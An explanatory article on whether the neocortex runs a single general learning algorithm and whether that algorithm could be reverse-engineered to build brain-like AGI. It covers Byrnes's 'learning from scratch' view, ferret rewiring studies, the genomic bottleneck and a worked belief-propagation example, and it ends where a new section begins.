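# Reverse-engineering the learning algorithm of the neocortex and building it by design

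## The neocortex and what its learning algorithm would be

The neocortex, or cortex, is the layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain. In humans it supports perception, language, planning and voluntary movement, yet its tissue looks much the same throughout. Some neuroscientists and AI researchers infer from this that the whole sheet runs a single learning algorithm, one rule by which it changes with experience. If they are right, people might work out the rule, write it as code, and build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can learn and do essentially any intellectual work a person can. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has made the longest case that this could happen. He calls the result brain-like AGI, a machine that uses the brain's main principles of learning and inference without copying its neurons one by one.

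### The sheet and its wiring

Mahon (2024), in *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, puts the human cortex at 75 to 84 per cent of the brain by mass or volume, with 12 to 16 billion neurons. That is only about a fifth of the brain's neurons, since most of the others are small cells in the cerebellum, at the back of the head. (The usual total is 86 billion, but Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the data support only a range, from 61 to 99 billion.)

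The neocortex is a thin, heavily folded sheet. *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* reports that the grey matter in one hemisphere was 2 to 4 mm thick and had a surface of about 940 square centimetres, more than half of it hidden inside the folds. The cortex of two such hemispheres, laid flat, would cover about three sheets of A4 paper.

Anatomists divide the neocortex into six layers by the size, shape and density of the cells, though the number and depth of the layers vary from region to region. Pyramidal cells, which excite the cells they contact and often send long fibres to other regions, make up 70 to 80 per cent of the neurons. Inhibitory cells, which damp the activity of others, make up 15 to 20 per cent (Luhmann, 2023, *Dynamics of neocortical networks*). Neurons meet at synapses. A single pyramidal cell in the upper layers of the human temporal lobe receives about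 20,000 synapses, and the brain learns largely by changing their strength.

Neuroscientists distinguish perhaps 200 areas in the human cortex and arrange the sensory ones in a rough hierarchy. Feedforward connections carry signals from areas near the senses to areas that respond to more complex features, and feedback connections run the other way. Most feedforward fibres start in the upper layers and end in layer 4, while most feedback fibres start in the deep layers and avoid layer 4. Markov, Vezoli and colleagues (2013), in *Anatomy of hierarchy*, traced these connections in macaque monkeys. They found more feedback pathways than feedforward ones, spanning more levels of the hierarchy, though the feedforward pathways tend to contain more neurons. Researchers still dispute what the feedback does. *Layer 6 corticocortical neurons are a major route* lists the usual suggestions, which include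 adjusting sensory processing, adding context and forming predictions.

The cortex also works in loops with the thalamus, a paired structure near the centre of the brain. Almost all sensory information passes through the thalamus to reach the cortex, and Borbély, Zalatnai and colleagues (2025), in *Corticothalamic feedback locally modulates network state*, describe a return projection from layer 6 about ten times the size of the incoming one. Other parts of the thalamus take much of their input from the cortex itself and relay it to further cortical areas. Koster and Mo (2026), in *The role of transthalamic pathways in perception*, review these routes, using evidence mostly from mice, and note that nobody has yet isolated a complete one in a behaving animal. *Specification of excitatory neurons in the developing cerebral cortex* estimates that only about one pyramidal-cell fibre in a hundred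 goes to targets below the cortex. But the synapses in the thalamic relays are unusually strong, so a theory of cortical learning cannot safely ignore these connections just because they are few.

### What the cortex learns and how it learns

A learning algorithm is different from what a system learns with it. Reading, for example, is learned. *The reading brain* (Ghuman, Fiez and Boring, 2026) points out that evolution cannot have shaped a circuit for reading, because writing is about 5,000 years old and literacy became widespread only in the past few hundred years. Yet literate adults have a patch on the underside of the left hemisphere, the visual word form area, that responds more strongly to written words than to other images.

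Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018), in *The emergence of the visual word form*, watched this patch appear by scanning ten six-year-olds six or seven times, starting before their first year of school. The children read between zero and seven words a minute at the start, an average of 33 by the end of that year, and 59 a year later. Spots of cortex specific to words emerged at the adult location as reading speed rose in the first months of school. The study is a weak test of what schooling does, because it followed only ten children and they were also growing older. However, *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex*, a randomised trial with five-year-olds, found that reading lessons changed visual responses differently from lessons in spoken language.

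In adults the skill is automatic. *Reading Reshapes Stimulus Selectivity in the Visual Word Form Area* (Chauhan, McCook and White, 2024) found that the area responds more strongly to strings of letters than to unfamiliar characters, even when people ignore both. *Intracerebral Electrical Stimulation of the Left Occipito-Temporal Cortex Induces Pure Alexia* (Marchive, Angelini and colleagues, 2025) reports that a patient temporarily lost the ability to read when researchers passed current into this part of the cortex.

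The patient had learned the circuit that the current disrupted. The learning algorithm is whatever changed the children's synapses between the first scan and the last. It was already operating before the first lesson, and it would presumably have worked as well for Chinese characters or musical notation. A perfect map of an adult's reading circuit might not reveal the algorithm, and someone who knew the algorithm would still have to supply the year of school to produce the circuit. Experimenters can study what has been learned separately from the process of learning it. *Functional brain activations correlated with association strength and prediction error* distinguishes how firmly people have linked a new symbol to a speech sound from the surprise that could drive them to change the link.

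Unlike learning to read, recognising a word is what researchers call inference, which means using what one has already learned to work out the likely causes of the present input. The word area's response is most selective 200 to 250 milliseconds after a word appears, whereas learning to read takes months.

The cortex's starting layout matters too. Ghuman and colleagues argue that the word area forms where it does because that spot is already connected to central vision and the language regions. Byrnes accepts a version of this point in the discussion under an early essay, *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*. He writes that human intelligence needs suitable wiring between regions and signals from outside the cortex, such as ones that mark speech sounds as worth attention. An engineer would need to supply this wiring and these signals as well as the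 learning rule.

### Marr's three levels

Understanding the cortex can mean understanding it at any of three levels, which the vision scientist David Marr distinguished in 1982. The computational level covers what problem a system solves and why its method suits that problem. The algorithmic level covers the steps the system follows and the form in which it holds information. The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

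The stomatogastric ganglion, a circuit of some thirty neurons in crustaceans, produces the rhythm that drives the animal's stomach. Biologists know its wiring, but after decades of recording and modelling they still cannot fully explain how the cells produce the rhythm. Its computation is easy to describe, since the circuit generates an oscillation, and Byrnes remarks that he could write one in a single line of code. He generalises that if a brain circuit does something useful, people can find out what the useful thing is and write ordinary code that does it, however convoluted the biology. The cortex is a harder case, because neuroscientists have no comparably simple and agreed statement of what it computes when it learns.

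The levels can also be used to test theories. In *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, O'Reilly (2026) asks whether a proposed rule is powerful enough to reach human-level intelligence, whether known brain circuits could carry it out, and whether the chemistry of synapses could make the required changes. He concludes, in a deliberately provocative claim, that only his own theory passes all three tests. This conclusion depends heavily on the first, computational test, where he holds that a cortical rule must approximate backpropagation, the method that trains today's large language models (LLMs), because nothing else has worked as well in machines. Backpropagation's success in machines is strong evidence about what engineers can make work, but weaker evidence about how the brain learns.

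### Deep networks and graphical models

Theories of the cortex draw mainly on deep networks and probabilistic graphical models. Suppose a model of each kind has to read the word CAT with a smudge over the middle letter.

A deep network stacks many layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, one for each connection, adds up the results and passes on a new number. The first layer takes in pixels, and the last produces a score for every word the network can report. The units are only loosely modelled on neurons. It takes five to eight layers of them to match the complexity of one biological neuron, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025).

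The weights start out random, so the scores are worthless at first. During training, a program compares the output with the right answer and measures the error. Backpropagation then works back from the output, layer by layer, and computes for every weight how much a small change would raise or lower that error. The program shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats the process, often over millions of examples. This solves the credit assignment problem of deciding which of a vast number of connections to change after a mistake. LLMs get most of their initial training this way, with the next piece of text as the right answer.

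A probabilistic graphical model is a network of variables whose links specify how the probability of one depends on others. A reading model might have a variable for the word, one for each letter and more for the pen strokes. Its links would encode that CAT has an A in the middle and that an A usually has a crossbar. To identify the smudged middle letter, the model combines evidence from the strokes and the context. The clear C and T leave CAT, COT and CUT as candidates. A trace of crossbar makes A more likely, which makes CAT more likely. A sentence about pets would also raise the probability of CAT, and so of A. The model can compute these probabilities by belief propagation, in which neighbouring variables exchange summaries of their evidence until the probabilities settle.

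The same links also make this a generative model, which predicts what the input looks like given its causes. Following the links down from the word CAT produces letters and strokes. Inference runs the other way, from the strokes to their likely cause. The model learns by adjusting the probabilities on the links to make the training examples more likely. When every variable is visible, counting is often enough to set these probabilities. When some are hidden, the program infers their probable values, adjusts the probabilities on the links to fit, and repeats.

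A single weight in a deep network rarely means anything by itself, whereas a link in a graphical model describes how variables are related. The standard deep network computes its answer in one pass from input to output. A graphical model may need repeated passes back and forth, but it can use the same links to answer different questions, such as what a smudged letter was or how the whole word should look. Backpropagation also needs an error signal that travels back through the whole network, while a graphical model that has inferred its hidden variables can often update each link from the variables it joins.

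Deep networks and probabilistic models overlap in practice. Deep networks can be generative, as LLMs are, and O'Reilly points out that gradient descent, the step-by-step correction that backpropagation makes possible, can also train probabilistic models. Anatomy doesn't show which kind of model the cortex uses. Markov and colleagues describe theories in which perception is an inference made by combining incoming signals with stored generative representations. The cortex's many feedback fibres fit those theories, but they could also carry the corrections that a deep network needs.

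### Reimplementation, emulation and brain-like chips

Byrnes has in mind a reimplementation, in which programmers would write new code that follows the cortex's principles of learning and inference and run it on ordinary computers. The program would start without knowledge and would have to learn to read, as a child does.

Emulation means copying a particular brain neuron by neuron, including its memories and skills. An emulation of a literate adult could read at once. Its makers would not need to know how reading works, but they would need extraordinarily detailed measurements of the brain. Luhmann notes that even the most detailed wiring diagram leaves out how strong each synapse is, whether it excites or inhibits, and how it releases its chemical transmitter. He describes how Henry Markram and colleagues digitally reconstructed about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses from the cortex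 of young rats. The reconstruction reproduced activity recorded in living animals, although it was based on brain slices that had lost most of their inputs from elsewhere. The human cortex has roughly 400,000 times as many neurons as the reconstruction. Byrnes doubts that even a scan of every neuron and synapse would preserve a person's character, and he expects AGI to arrive before emulation.

Neuromorphic hardware consists of chips whose circuits imitate neurons, often by exchanging brief pulses. Its main attraction is efficiency, since the brain runs on about 20 watts. Such a chip can run a learning algorithm but does not supply one. Byrnes sees no sign that AGI will depend on this hardware. He estimates that a computer could use 10,000 times as much power as a brain, or about 200 kilowatts, before its electricity cost as much as a worker on his local minimum wage. A commenter on his essay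 replied that robots with brain-sized computers would eventually need neuromorphic chips. That may well be right, but it concerns the machine's size and running cost, not whether the algorithm works.

People disagree about timing partly because they confuse these projects. Many neuroscientists expect the study of the brain to take centuries, and Byrnes agrees if the aim is to explain every calculation and its mechanism. He guessed that finding a working algorithm would take a few decades, based on what he called a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling".

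### From the cortex to a forecast

The argument from the cortex's uniform tissue to a forecast about AI depends on several assumptions, including that the cortex runs one algorithm, or at most a few. If vision, language and planning each relied on a separate evolved mechanism, engineers would have to work out each one.

People also have to be able to identify the algorithm. O'Reilly believes he has, though in earlier slides, *Predictive Error-Driven Learning in the Brain*, he called it embarrassing how little researchers knew about learning in the neocortex. But a reviewer of a different model, in *Understanding neural circuit principles for representation learning through joint-embedding predictive architectures*, wrote that the field was still looking for a simple model that explains how the cortex learns.

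People must then be able to code the algorithm and run it at a useful size. Even if they can, it might not change the expected date of AGI. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* notes that many of the developments behind AI's recent success diverged from neuroscience. If deep networks can reach AGI without help from the cortex, the cortical algorithm would change the expected date only by getting there sooner, perhaps because it needed much less data or computation. If they can't, the date could depend on the cortical algorithm.

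## Whether the cortex runs one general learning algorithm

In 1978 the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that every part of the neocortex performs the same basic operation. Visual cortex would then differ from auditory cortex mainly because its signals come from the eyes instead of the ears. He thought the repeating unit was the cortical column, a narrow patch running through all the layers of the cortex. Jeff Hawkins later built a theory of intelligence around the column.

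The proposal has never won general agreement. Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014) wrote in *The atoms of neural computation* that after nearly four decades researchers still had no consensus on whether the cortex repeats a single circuit. Part of the disagreement arises because people argue about two questions at once: whether different regions learn by the same algorithm, and how much of what a brain can do is inborn. These questions are separate, since an animal could have many instincts and a uniform cortex, or no instincts and many learning algorithms.

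The oldest evidence for uniformity is that cortical tissue has similar layers and cell types almost everywhere. Some evolutionarily older cortex has only three layers, but intermediate forms connect it to the six-layered kind. Byrnes argues in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (last revised January 2026) that this gradual variation looks more like one algorithm with different settings than like separate algorithms. A neural network still learns if someone makes one of its layers a little smaller, but there is no series of useful programs between one that sorts lists and one that solves logic puzzles.

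But similar-looking tissue could contain different circuits. Marcus, Marblestone and Dean's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a companion to their article, suggests that cells of the same shape and position might carry different molecular tags in different areas. The tags would guide the last stage of wiring, and the difference would not be visible under a microscope that showed only shapes and layers.

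### Ferrets that saw with auditory cortex

Mriganka Sur's group at MIT tested the idea by routing visual input to the auditory cortex of ferrets. Within a day of a ferret's birth, surgeons removed some of the normal targets of the fibres from the eye and cut the fibres that carry auditory signals to the thalamus. They did not touch the cortex itself. Fibres from the eye then grew into the auditory part of the thalamus, which still sent its output to primary auditory cortex.

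In *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*, Roe, Pallas and colleagues found that the primary auditory cortex developed a two-dimensional map of what the eye sees. It normally has a one-dimensional map of sound frequency.

Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, tested whether rewired auditory cortex develops the orientation map found in normal visual cortex. Neurons in normal visual cortex respond best to edges at a particular angle, and they form an orderly map with "pinwheels", points where all the preferred angles meet. The researchers showed striped patterns to four rewired ferrets and three normal ones while imaging their brains. Neurons in the rewired auditory cortex were as sharply tuned to angle as those in normal visual cortex, but their map was cruder, with 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre compared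 with 4.5 in normal visual cortex.

The wiring within the cortex had changed too. A tracer injected at one spot revealed about 12 patches of connected cells in both rewired auditory cortex and normal visual cortex, compared with 4 in normal auditory cortex. The patches in rewired cortex were larger than those in normal visual cortex, though. Sur told MIT News that the rewired cortex had "less graceful organization" than normal visual cortex.

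The group also trained ferrets, rewired on one side of the brain, to respond differently to light and sound. The animals still responded to light as light when it could reach the cortex only by the rewired route. *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) describes the crucial control: destroying the rewired auditory cortex largely abolished the response to light but spared the response to sound. The ferrets could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones through this route, though less sharply than with normal vision.

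*Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex* reports that some neurons in normal ferret auditory cortex respond to light, so the surgery may partly have amplified existing responses. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Sharma and colleagues found no visual signal when they imaged the auditory cortex of two unoperated ferrets, and scattered light-sensitive cells are very different from an orientation map.

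Marcus and colleagues raise the more serious difficulty that all these results come from primary sensory areas, which may share a design for recognising patterns that other regions lack. The eye's fibres were also guided partly by molecular cues common to the visual and auditory areas. As of 2014, the group knew of no published success in sending visual input to prefrontal cortex, which supports planning. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes surgery that induced fibres from the eye to grow into the thalamic relay for touch, but touch also has a primary sensory area.

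Makin and Krakauer use the ferret experiments to argue that cortex never takes on a truly new function. In their view, auditory cortex already had the necessary circuit, in which input arrives in layer 4, excitatory loops amplify it and inhibition sharpens it. The surgery only supplied a different signal. This argument challenges the idea that a brain area can change its job, but it supports Mountcastle's hypothesis, since it means that auditory and visual cortex performed much the same operation all along. The ferrets are therefore good evidence that primary sensory areas share an algorithm, but they provide almost no evidence about prefrontal cortex.

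### Blind readers, early strokes and critical periods

People who are blind from birth offer a natural version of the experiment. Scans show activity in their primary visual cortex when they read Braille by touch. In one study, magnetic pulses that briefly disrupted the cortex at the back of the head doubled reading errors compared with pulses into the air.

Makin and Krakauer doubt that touch had taken over visual cortex. The pulses did more harm there than over the touch area for the reading hand, which is odd if visual cortex was only assisting with touch. Later researchers found that such pulses also impair blind people's processing of word meanings, so the Braille errors may have come from disrupted language processing. Repeated pulses also spread beyond their target. Most of the responses to touch and sound were in higher visual areas, which may handle several senses even in sighted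 people. Blindness might only strengthen connections that everyone has. If so, the cortex could still be uniform, but blind readers would be much weaker evidence of that than the ferrets.

Early strokes show that patches of cortex are not freely interchangeable. Most babies who have a stroke around the time of birth have lifelong disabilities, even though the rest of their cortex is as adaptable as it will ever be. Language sometimes recovers well, but then it relies on the mirror-image areas of the right hemisphere, which already process some language in healthy people. The cortex could still run one general learning algorithm, because a patch that lacks the right long-range connections cannot take over a function however well it learns.

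Critical periods are stretches of early life when experience has unusually large effects. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel kept one eye of newborn kittens closed for several months. The great majority of neurons they then recorded in visual cortex responded only to the eye that had stayed open, and the kittens saw poorly with the other. Closing an adult cat's eye had far less effect. The timing of critical periods is presumably inborn, so the newborn brain is probably not a blank slate. Inborn timing is still compatible with a shared algorithm, since engineers routinely change how fast a network learns during training. An engineer copying the cortex might need to copy this timing as well as the algorithm.

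### Learning from scratch

Byrnes's central claim is that the whole cortex "learns from scratch", along with the cerebellum and the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex involved in choosing actions. He means that the output of these parts at first helps the animal no more often than chance and becomes useful only through learning during the animal's life. A deep network with random starting weights fits this definition, and so does an empty flash drive. By his figures, the cortex and striatum make up about 80 per cent of the human brain by volume and the cerebellum about 10 per cent.

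His total is "over 90 per cent". It was 96 per cent until July 2024, when he removed the thalamus and the pallidum, another deep structure, because parts of them seemed to do other things. The main exceptions are the brainstem and hypothalamus, which he thinks work from birth and supply the brain's basic motivations.

In Byrnes's account, a cortex that learns from scratch is not a blank slate, because the genes supply its learning algorithm, inference method, large-scale wiring and settings such as each area's learning rate. He says a cortex with 50,000 different algorithms in 50,000 patches would still count as learning from scratch. He does not believe there are that many, and he argues that uniformity makes learning from scratch more likely, because it is hard to see how else identical machinery could come to do such different jobs.

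Young animals' innate abilities do not refute the idea that the cortex runs one general learning algorithm, because they do not show which part of the brain is responsible. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) points out that a colt walks within hours of birth and a spider hunts from birth. Deer mice dig the burrows typical of their species even when raised by another species. Zador concludes that most animal behaviour comes from the genome, with learning added on top. But at least some instincts do not need the cortex. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects birds overhead and connects directly to another that makes them run. Zador argues against the blank slate, but he also accepts that visual and auditory cortex have similar wiring and that the cortex may reuse one basic circuit with minor variations, which is close to Mountcastle's view of cortical uniformity.

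Evidence from human infants is harder to interpret. Infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, and Zador notes that monkeys raised without seeing a face prefer faces on first exposure. *Complex computation from developmental priors* lists recognizing face-like objects in the womb as an innate ability. Byrnes replies that the brainstem processes visual information too. He cites a 2023 review by Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, who hold that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth. He also distrusts some of the experiments. Researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns really imitate an adult who sticks out their tongue, and flashing lights and bursts of music seem to make newborns stick out their tongues too. By three months, an infant has also had about 4 million waking seconds to learn.

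A commenter on the essay described evidence against Byrnes that is better because it comes from the cortex itself. When researchers keep an animal's eyes shut from before they would normally open, neurons in its visual cortex still prefer edges at particular angles. Byrnes allows in a footnote that the cortex might start learning before birth, perhaps by practicing on waves of spontaneous activity in the retina. This is plausible but makes the hypothesis harder to test, since a skilled newborn no longer counts against it. The informative experiment would be to block the waves and see whether the neurons still develop these preferences.

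Byrnes says his confidence comes mostly from years of assuming the hypothesis and finding that he could still explain facts about the brain and behaviour. This is a reasonable way to choose a research programme, but other people have less reason to be persuaded, because a flexible theory can fit many facts.

### What fits in a genome

The human genome is small compared with the brain it helps to build. It has about 3 billion letters, and each is one of four possibilities, so it carries two bits. Zador estimates the brain at 100 billion neurons with at least 1,000 synapses each. Naming one neuron out of 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so a full list of connections would need 37 bits for every synapse:

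- Genome: 3 × 10⁹ letters × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits, or about 750 megabytes.
- Wiring: 10¹⁴ synapses × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 terabytes.

A list of all the brain's connections would be about 600,000 times too large for the genome, even if the genome held nothing else and the list left out the strength of each synapse. Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. Genes must therefore specify rules for wiring a brain, and such rules can be very short. For example, the rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" would wire a grid of any size.

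Byrnes applies the argument to granule cells, tiny neurons that he believes mix their inputs more or less at random so that later cells can pick out the useful combinations. The cerebellum has about 50 billion of them. Storing even one bit per cell would take 6.25 gigabytes, eight times the size of the whole genome. If the genome cannot specify the mixture, the cells that receive it have to learn what it means. He thinks layer 4 of many cortical areas works the same way, but his critic reasonably replies that neighbouring cells in layer 4 of sensory cortex tend to respond to similar things and that their connections to the layers above are not random. This makes the argument weaker for the cortex than for the cerebellum.

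An animal with a small genome can still be born with useful abilities. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) trained a "genomic" network with about 2,000 parameters to generate the weights of a larger network, which had about 600,000 weights and read handwritten digits. Without further training, the larger network read 94 per cent of digits correctly, compared with 98 per cent for a fully trained network and 10 per cent for a random one. A network that classified colour photographs started at 76 per cent accuracy with 92-fold compression, while full training reached 89 per cent.

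A short set of rules can therefore encode a real skill. But the compression was a few hundredfold, and performance fell to 79 per cent at about a thousandfold. The cortex would need roughly a hundred thousandfold or more. The inherited weights were also specialised. When Shuvaev and colleagues switched the digit-reading network to pictures of clothing, it learned slightly more slowly than a network with random weights. A similar trade-off might apply to evolution, with detailed inherited knowledge helping with expected tasks but hindering new ones.

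The genome's 750 megabytes could also hold thousands of sizeable programs, so its size allows for more than one algorithm. The online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* gives a tighter limit on what is specifically human. People and chimpanzees differ in about 125 million letters of DNA, which is 250 million bits or roughly 31 megabytes, including every difference in the body as well as the brain. The step from an ape's brain to ours must therefore have a fairly compact description. These figures don't show whether the machinery we inherited from earlier mammals was uniform.

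### The case for a toolkit

Marcus, Marblestone and Dean suggest that the cortex contains a set of distinct building blocks, like the basic instructions of a microprocessor. Their provisional list of ten computations includes variable binding, the ability to attach any particular item to a general role, such as "dog" to the subject of a sentence. Byrnes (2020), in *Gary Marcus vs Cortical Uniformity*, tried to derive each item on the list from one algorithm that builds and combines small predictive models. Five of the ten show how much the two accounts differ.

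| Computation | Where Marcus and colleagues place it | How Byrnes gets it from one algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Prefrontal cortex | Active models fade gradually instead of switching off |
| Putting events in order | Language, motor and prefrontal areas | Models in every area include time |
| Decision making | Prefrontal cortex and the basal ganglia beneath it | The basal ganglia boost whichever cortical pattern promises the most reward |
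| Routing information | Many areas | Each active model sends its predictions where they apply |
| Variable binding | Prefrontal loops and higher areas | Models for "you", "jump" and noun-verb order combine into "You jump" |

Byrnes later added a warning that the essay contains mistakes, and he had not coded the algorithm he described. The "You jump" example also leaves out the hard part, keeping track of roles in sentences with several nouns. On the other side, Marcus and colleagues call their own list a preliminary guess.

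Byrnes points out that engineers can train the transformer, the type of deep network behind LLMs, to produce text, images, music or instructions for a robot. Since one learning algorithm can yield such different abilities, the variety of things the cortex computes is weak evidence that it uses many learning algorithms.

Physical differences between areas are better evidence. Marcus and colleagues report that pyramidal cells in prefrontal cortex have up to 23 times as many spines, the small bumps that receive most excitatory synapses, as those in primary visual cortex. Of the inhibitory cells they compare, one class makes up about 75 per cent in visual cortex, while a different class is the most common in prefrontal cortex, at about 45 per cent. Motor cortex has little or no layer 4, and its strongest local connections run down from layer 2 to layer 5, whereas sensory areas have prominent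 local connections running upwards.

In 2018 the Allen Institute for Brain Science sorted about 24,000 cells from the visual cortex and a frontal motor area of mice by gene activity. Most types of inhibitory neuron appeared in both areas, but most types of excitatory neuron appeared in only one.

If each type of excitatory neuron learned in its own way, that would be strong evidence against a single cortical learning algorithm, but the types may not differ in how they learn. Marcus and colleagues cite evidence that genes in deep pyramidal cells help determine which distant regions the cells connect to, and say that nobody knows whether a similar code governs local circuits. Some of the diversity in the atlases could therefore reflect cells of the same kind that connect to different regions.

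Cell types matter to computation in at least one model. *Toward a foundational brain model of intelligence* (Wang, 2026) describes a network trained to sort cards by a rule that kept changing. Its performance dropped to chance when researchers silenced one type of inhibitory cell. The paper also reviews evidence that activity changes on different timescales along the cortical hierarchy, which could reflect different parameter settings of the same algorithm.

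Recordings of what neurons respond to are less helpful for deciding whether the cortex runs one algorithm. Researchers at Columbia's Zuckerman Institute compared neurons across 43 regions of mouse cortex and found specialised responses in primary sensory areas and much more varied ones elsewhere. One algorithm could produce that pattern from the differences in the regions' inputs alone.

The differences in local wiring are the strongest evidence here against a single learning algorithm, because a synapse can learn only from signals that reach it. Inborn skills, critical periods and an innate wiring plan suggest that the cortex doesn't start as a blank slate, but they are compatible with a single algorithm. The best test would be to expose the same kind of synapse in two areas to the same activity and see whether it changes by the same rule.

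### Regional settings or separate algorithms

Two cortical areas run the same algorithm with different settings if an engineer could turn one into the other by adjusting quantities such as the speed of learning, the number of cells or how long activity lasts, with learning still working at every step. If the change would require a new procedure, they run different algorithms. Some cases will be unclear, but the distinction matters a lot in practice.

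If the cortex runs one learning algorithm, most of the scientific work would be done once someone thoroughly understood a single area. Byrnes expects that a researcher who really understood one patch of six-layered cortex would be well on the way to understanding the rest. An engineer would still need the settings and the wiring plan. A widely used map divides the human cortex into 180 areas, which allows 32,220 possible one-way links between them, and recording which ones exist would take about 4 kilobytes. Strengths and timetables would add to this, but people can copy this kind of information from anatomical studies. Some of this information may be unnecessary, since some infants recover fully from brain damage.

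Marblestone, one of the three who proposed the toolkit, has described an intermediate possibility. In Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience*, he recalls proposing in 2016 that evolution built many specialised cost functions (measures of error or success) to train different parts of the cortex. He now writes favourably about Byrnes's division of the brain into parts that learn and parts that steer the learning. On this view, the learning rule could be the same everywhere, but an engineer would still have to find out what each area is trained to improve.

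If the cortex runs many algorithms, engineers would probably work out some before others, and they would also have to make them work together. A program built from only the sensory algorithm might see very well but be unable to plan. Reverse-engineering ten algorithms would take a long research programme, and reverse-engineering thousands might not be feasible.

But some items in the toolkit would be easy to replace. Computers have had reliable working memory from the start, and every programming language can assign a value to a variable. Byrnes also says his forecast does not depend on uniformity. People invented quantum mechanics, which has no counterpart in the environment where their brains evolved, and he cannot see how an elaborate collection of special-purpose tricks could have made that possible. He concludes that the brain's algorithms must exploit very general regularities, such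 as things being made of other things, and so must be fairly simple. This is a good reason to expect at least one powerful general learner somewhere in the brain, though the cortex may run other algorithms too.

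## The cortex as a probabilistic graphical model

If the cortex contains a powerful general learner, it might be a probabilistic graphical model, the kind of network that recovered the smudged A in CAT. In this proposal, each cortical area holds probabilities for the hidden causes of its input, such as edges in a low visual area and whole objects in a high one. Feedforward fibres carry evidence up the hierarchy, and feedback fibres carry expectations down. Researchers call the probabilities "beliefs", though they need not be conscious.

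*Hierarchical Bayesian Inference in the Visual Cortex* (Lee and Mumford, 2003) proposes that the first visual areas, V1 and V2, and the rest of the visual system carry out Bayesian inference by continually exchanging signals. This inference combines how probable each cause was beforehand with how well it explains the input. Lee and Mumford inferred the exchange from recordings in awake monkeys, which showed that the later responses of neurons in V1 and V2 were too complex for the traditional view of these neurons as fixed filters that pick out local features and pass them on.

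In the Kanizsa triangle, for example, people see the faint edges of a triangle across the blank space between three black discs, each with a wedge cut out. Dileep George, who works on both neuroscience and AI, says in a Lex Fridman Podcast interview, *Dileep George*, that recordings show neurons in the visual cortex signaling a real edge at once but an illusory one only after a delay. He attributes the delay to feedback, because higher areas have to infer a triangle before they can send back the expectation of an edge.

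Lee and Mumford suggested two algorithms for the exchange, particle filtering and belief propagation. Particle filtering represents a probability distribution as a set of many specific guesses. George and others later developed belief propagation into detailed models of the cortex.

### Belief propagation on one letter

Suppose a model has to decide whether a handwritten letter is an E or an F. The two differ only in the bottom bar. An E has the bar with probability 0.9, since writers sometimes leave it out, and an F has something like a bar with probability 0.1. The image is smudged where the bar would be, and the smudge has a likelihood of 0.3 if the bar is present and 0.7 if it is absent.

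Let λ stand for evidence coming from below and π for expectations coming from above. The model needs three formulas:

- Evidence sent up: λ(letter) = Σ P(bar state | letter) × λ(bar state), summed over "bar" and "no bar".
- Expectation sent down: π(bar state) = Σ P(bar state | letter) × π(letter), summed over E and F.
- Belief: P(x) = π(x) × λ(x), divided by the total over all values of x so that the beliefs add up to 1.

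The evidence for each letter is then:

- λ(E) = 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34
- λ(F) = 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.66

If E and F were equally likely to begin with, the probability of E is 0.34 and the probability of the bar is 0.30. Now suppose the rest of the word makes E 80 per cent likely:

- P(E) = (0.8 × 0.34) / (0.8 × 0.34 + 0.2 × 0.66) = 0.272 / 0.404 = 0.67
- π(bar) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74
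- P(bar) = (0.74 × 0.3) / (0.74 × 0.3 + 0.26 × 0.7) = 0.222 / 0.404 = 0.55

The pixels are the same as before, but the bar has gone from probably absent to probably present. If the cortex worked this way, cells that represent the bar would become more active once feedback arrived from areas that represent letters and words.

Larger networks use the same arithmetic. A variable i sends its neighbour j the message

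m(i→j) = Σ φ(i) × ψ(i, j) × (the product of the messages to i from all its other neighbours),

summed over the possible values of i. Here φ is whatever evidence or prior probability i has of its own, and ψ is the strength of the link for each pair of values. The message leaves out what j itself sent, because j would otherwise get its own evidence back and count it twice. To find the single best interpretation of an image, instead of a probability for every part of it, a programmer replaces the sum with a maximum.

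### One step of learning

The probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 also have to come from somewhere. Because the smudge may hide a bar, the model counts fractions of cases instead of whole ones, a method called expectation-maximisation. For each combination of letter and bar, it multiplies the expectation, the link and the evidence, then divides by the total of 0.404. The one image counts as:

| | Bar | No bar |
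|---|---|---|
| E | 0.535 | 0.139 |
| F | 0.015 | 0.312 |

Suppose the current probabilities come from ten earlier Es, nine with a bar, and ten earlier Fs, one with a bar. Adding the new fractions gives 9.535 barred Es out of 10.673, so the probability of a bar given E falls from 0.9 to 0.893. The probability given F falls from 0.1 to 0.098. Both drop because the smudge looked more like a missing bar than a present one.

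The update needs only the expectation for the letter and the evidence for the bar. Both are available at the link, which makes the update attractive as a theory of how synapses learn. Its weakness is that the model learns from its own guesses. If the word had led the model to infer the wrong letter, the update would have attributed the missing bar to that letter.

### Fitting the equations to cortical layers

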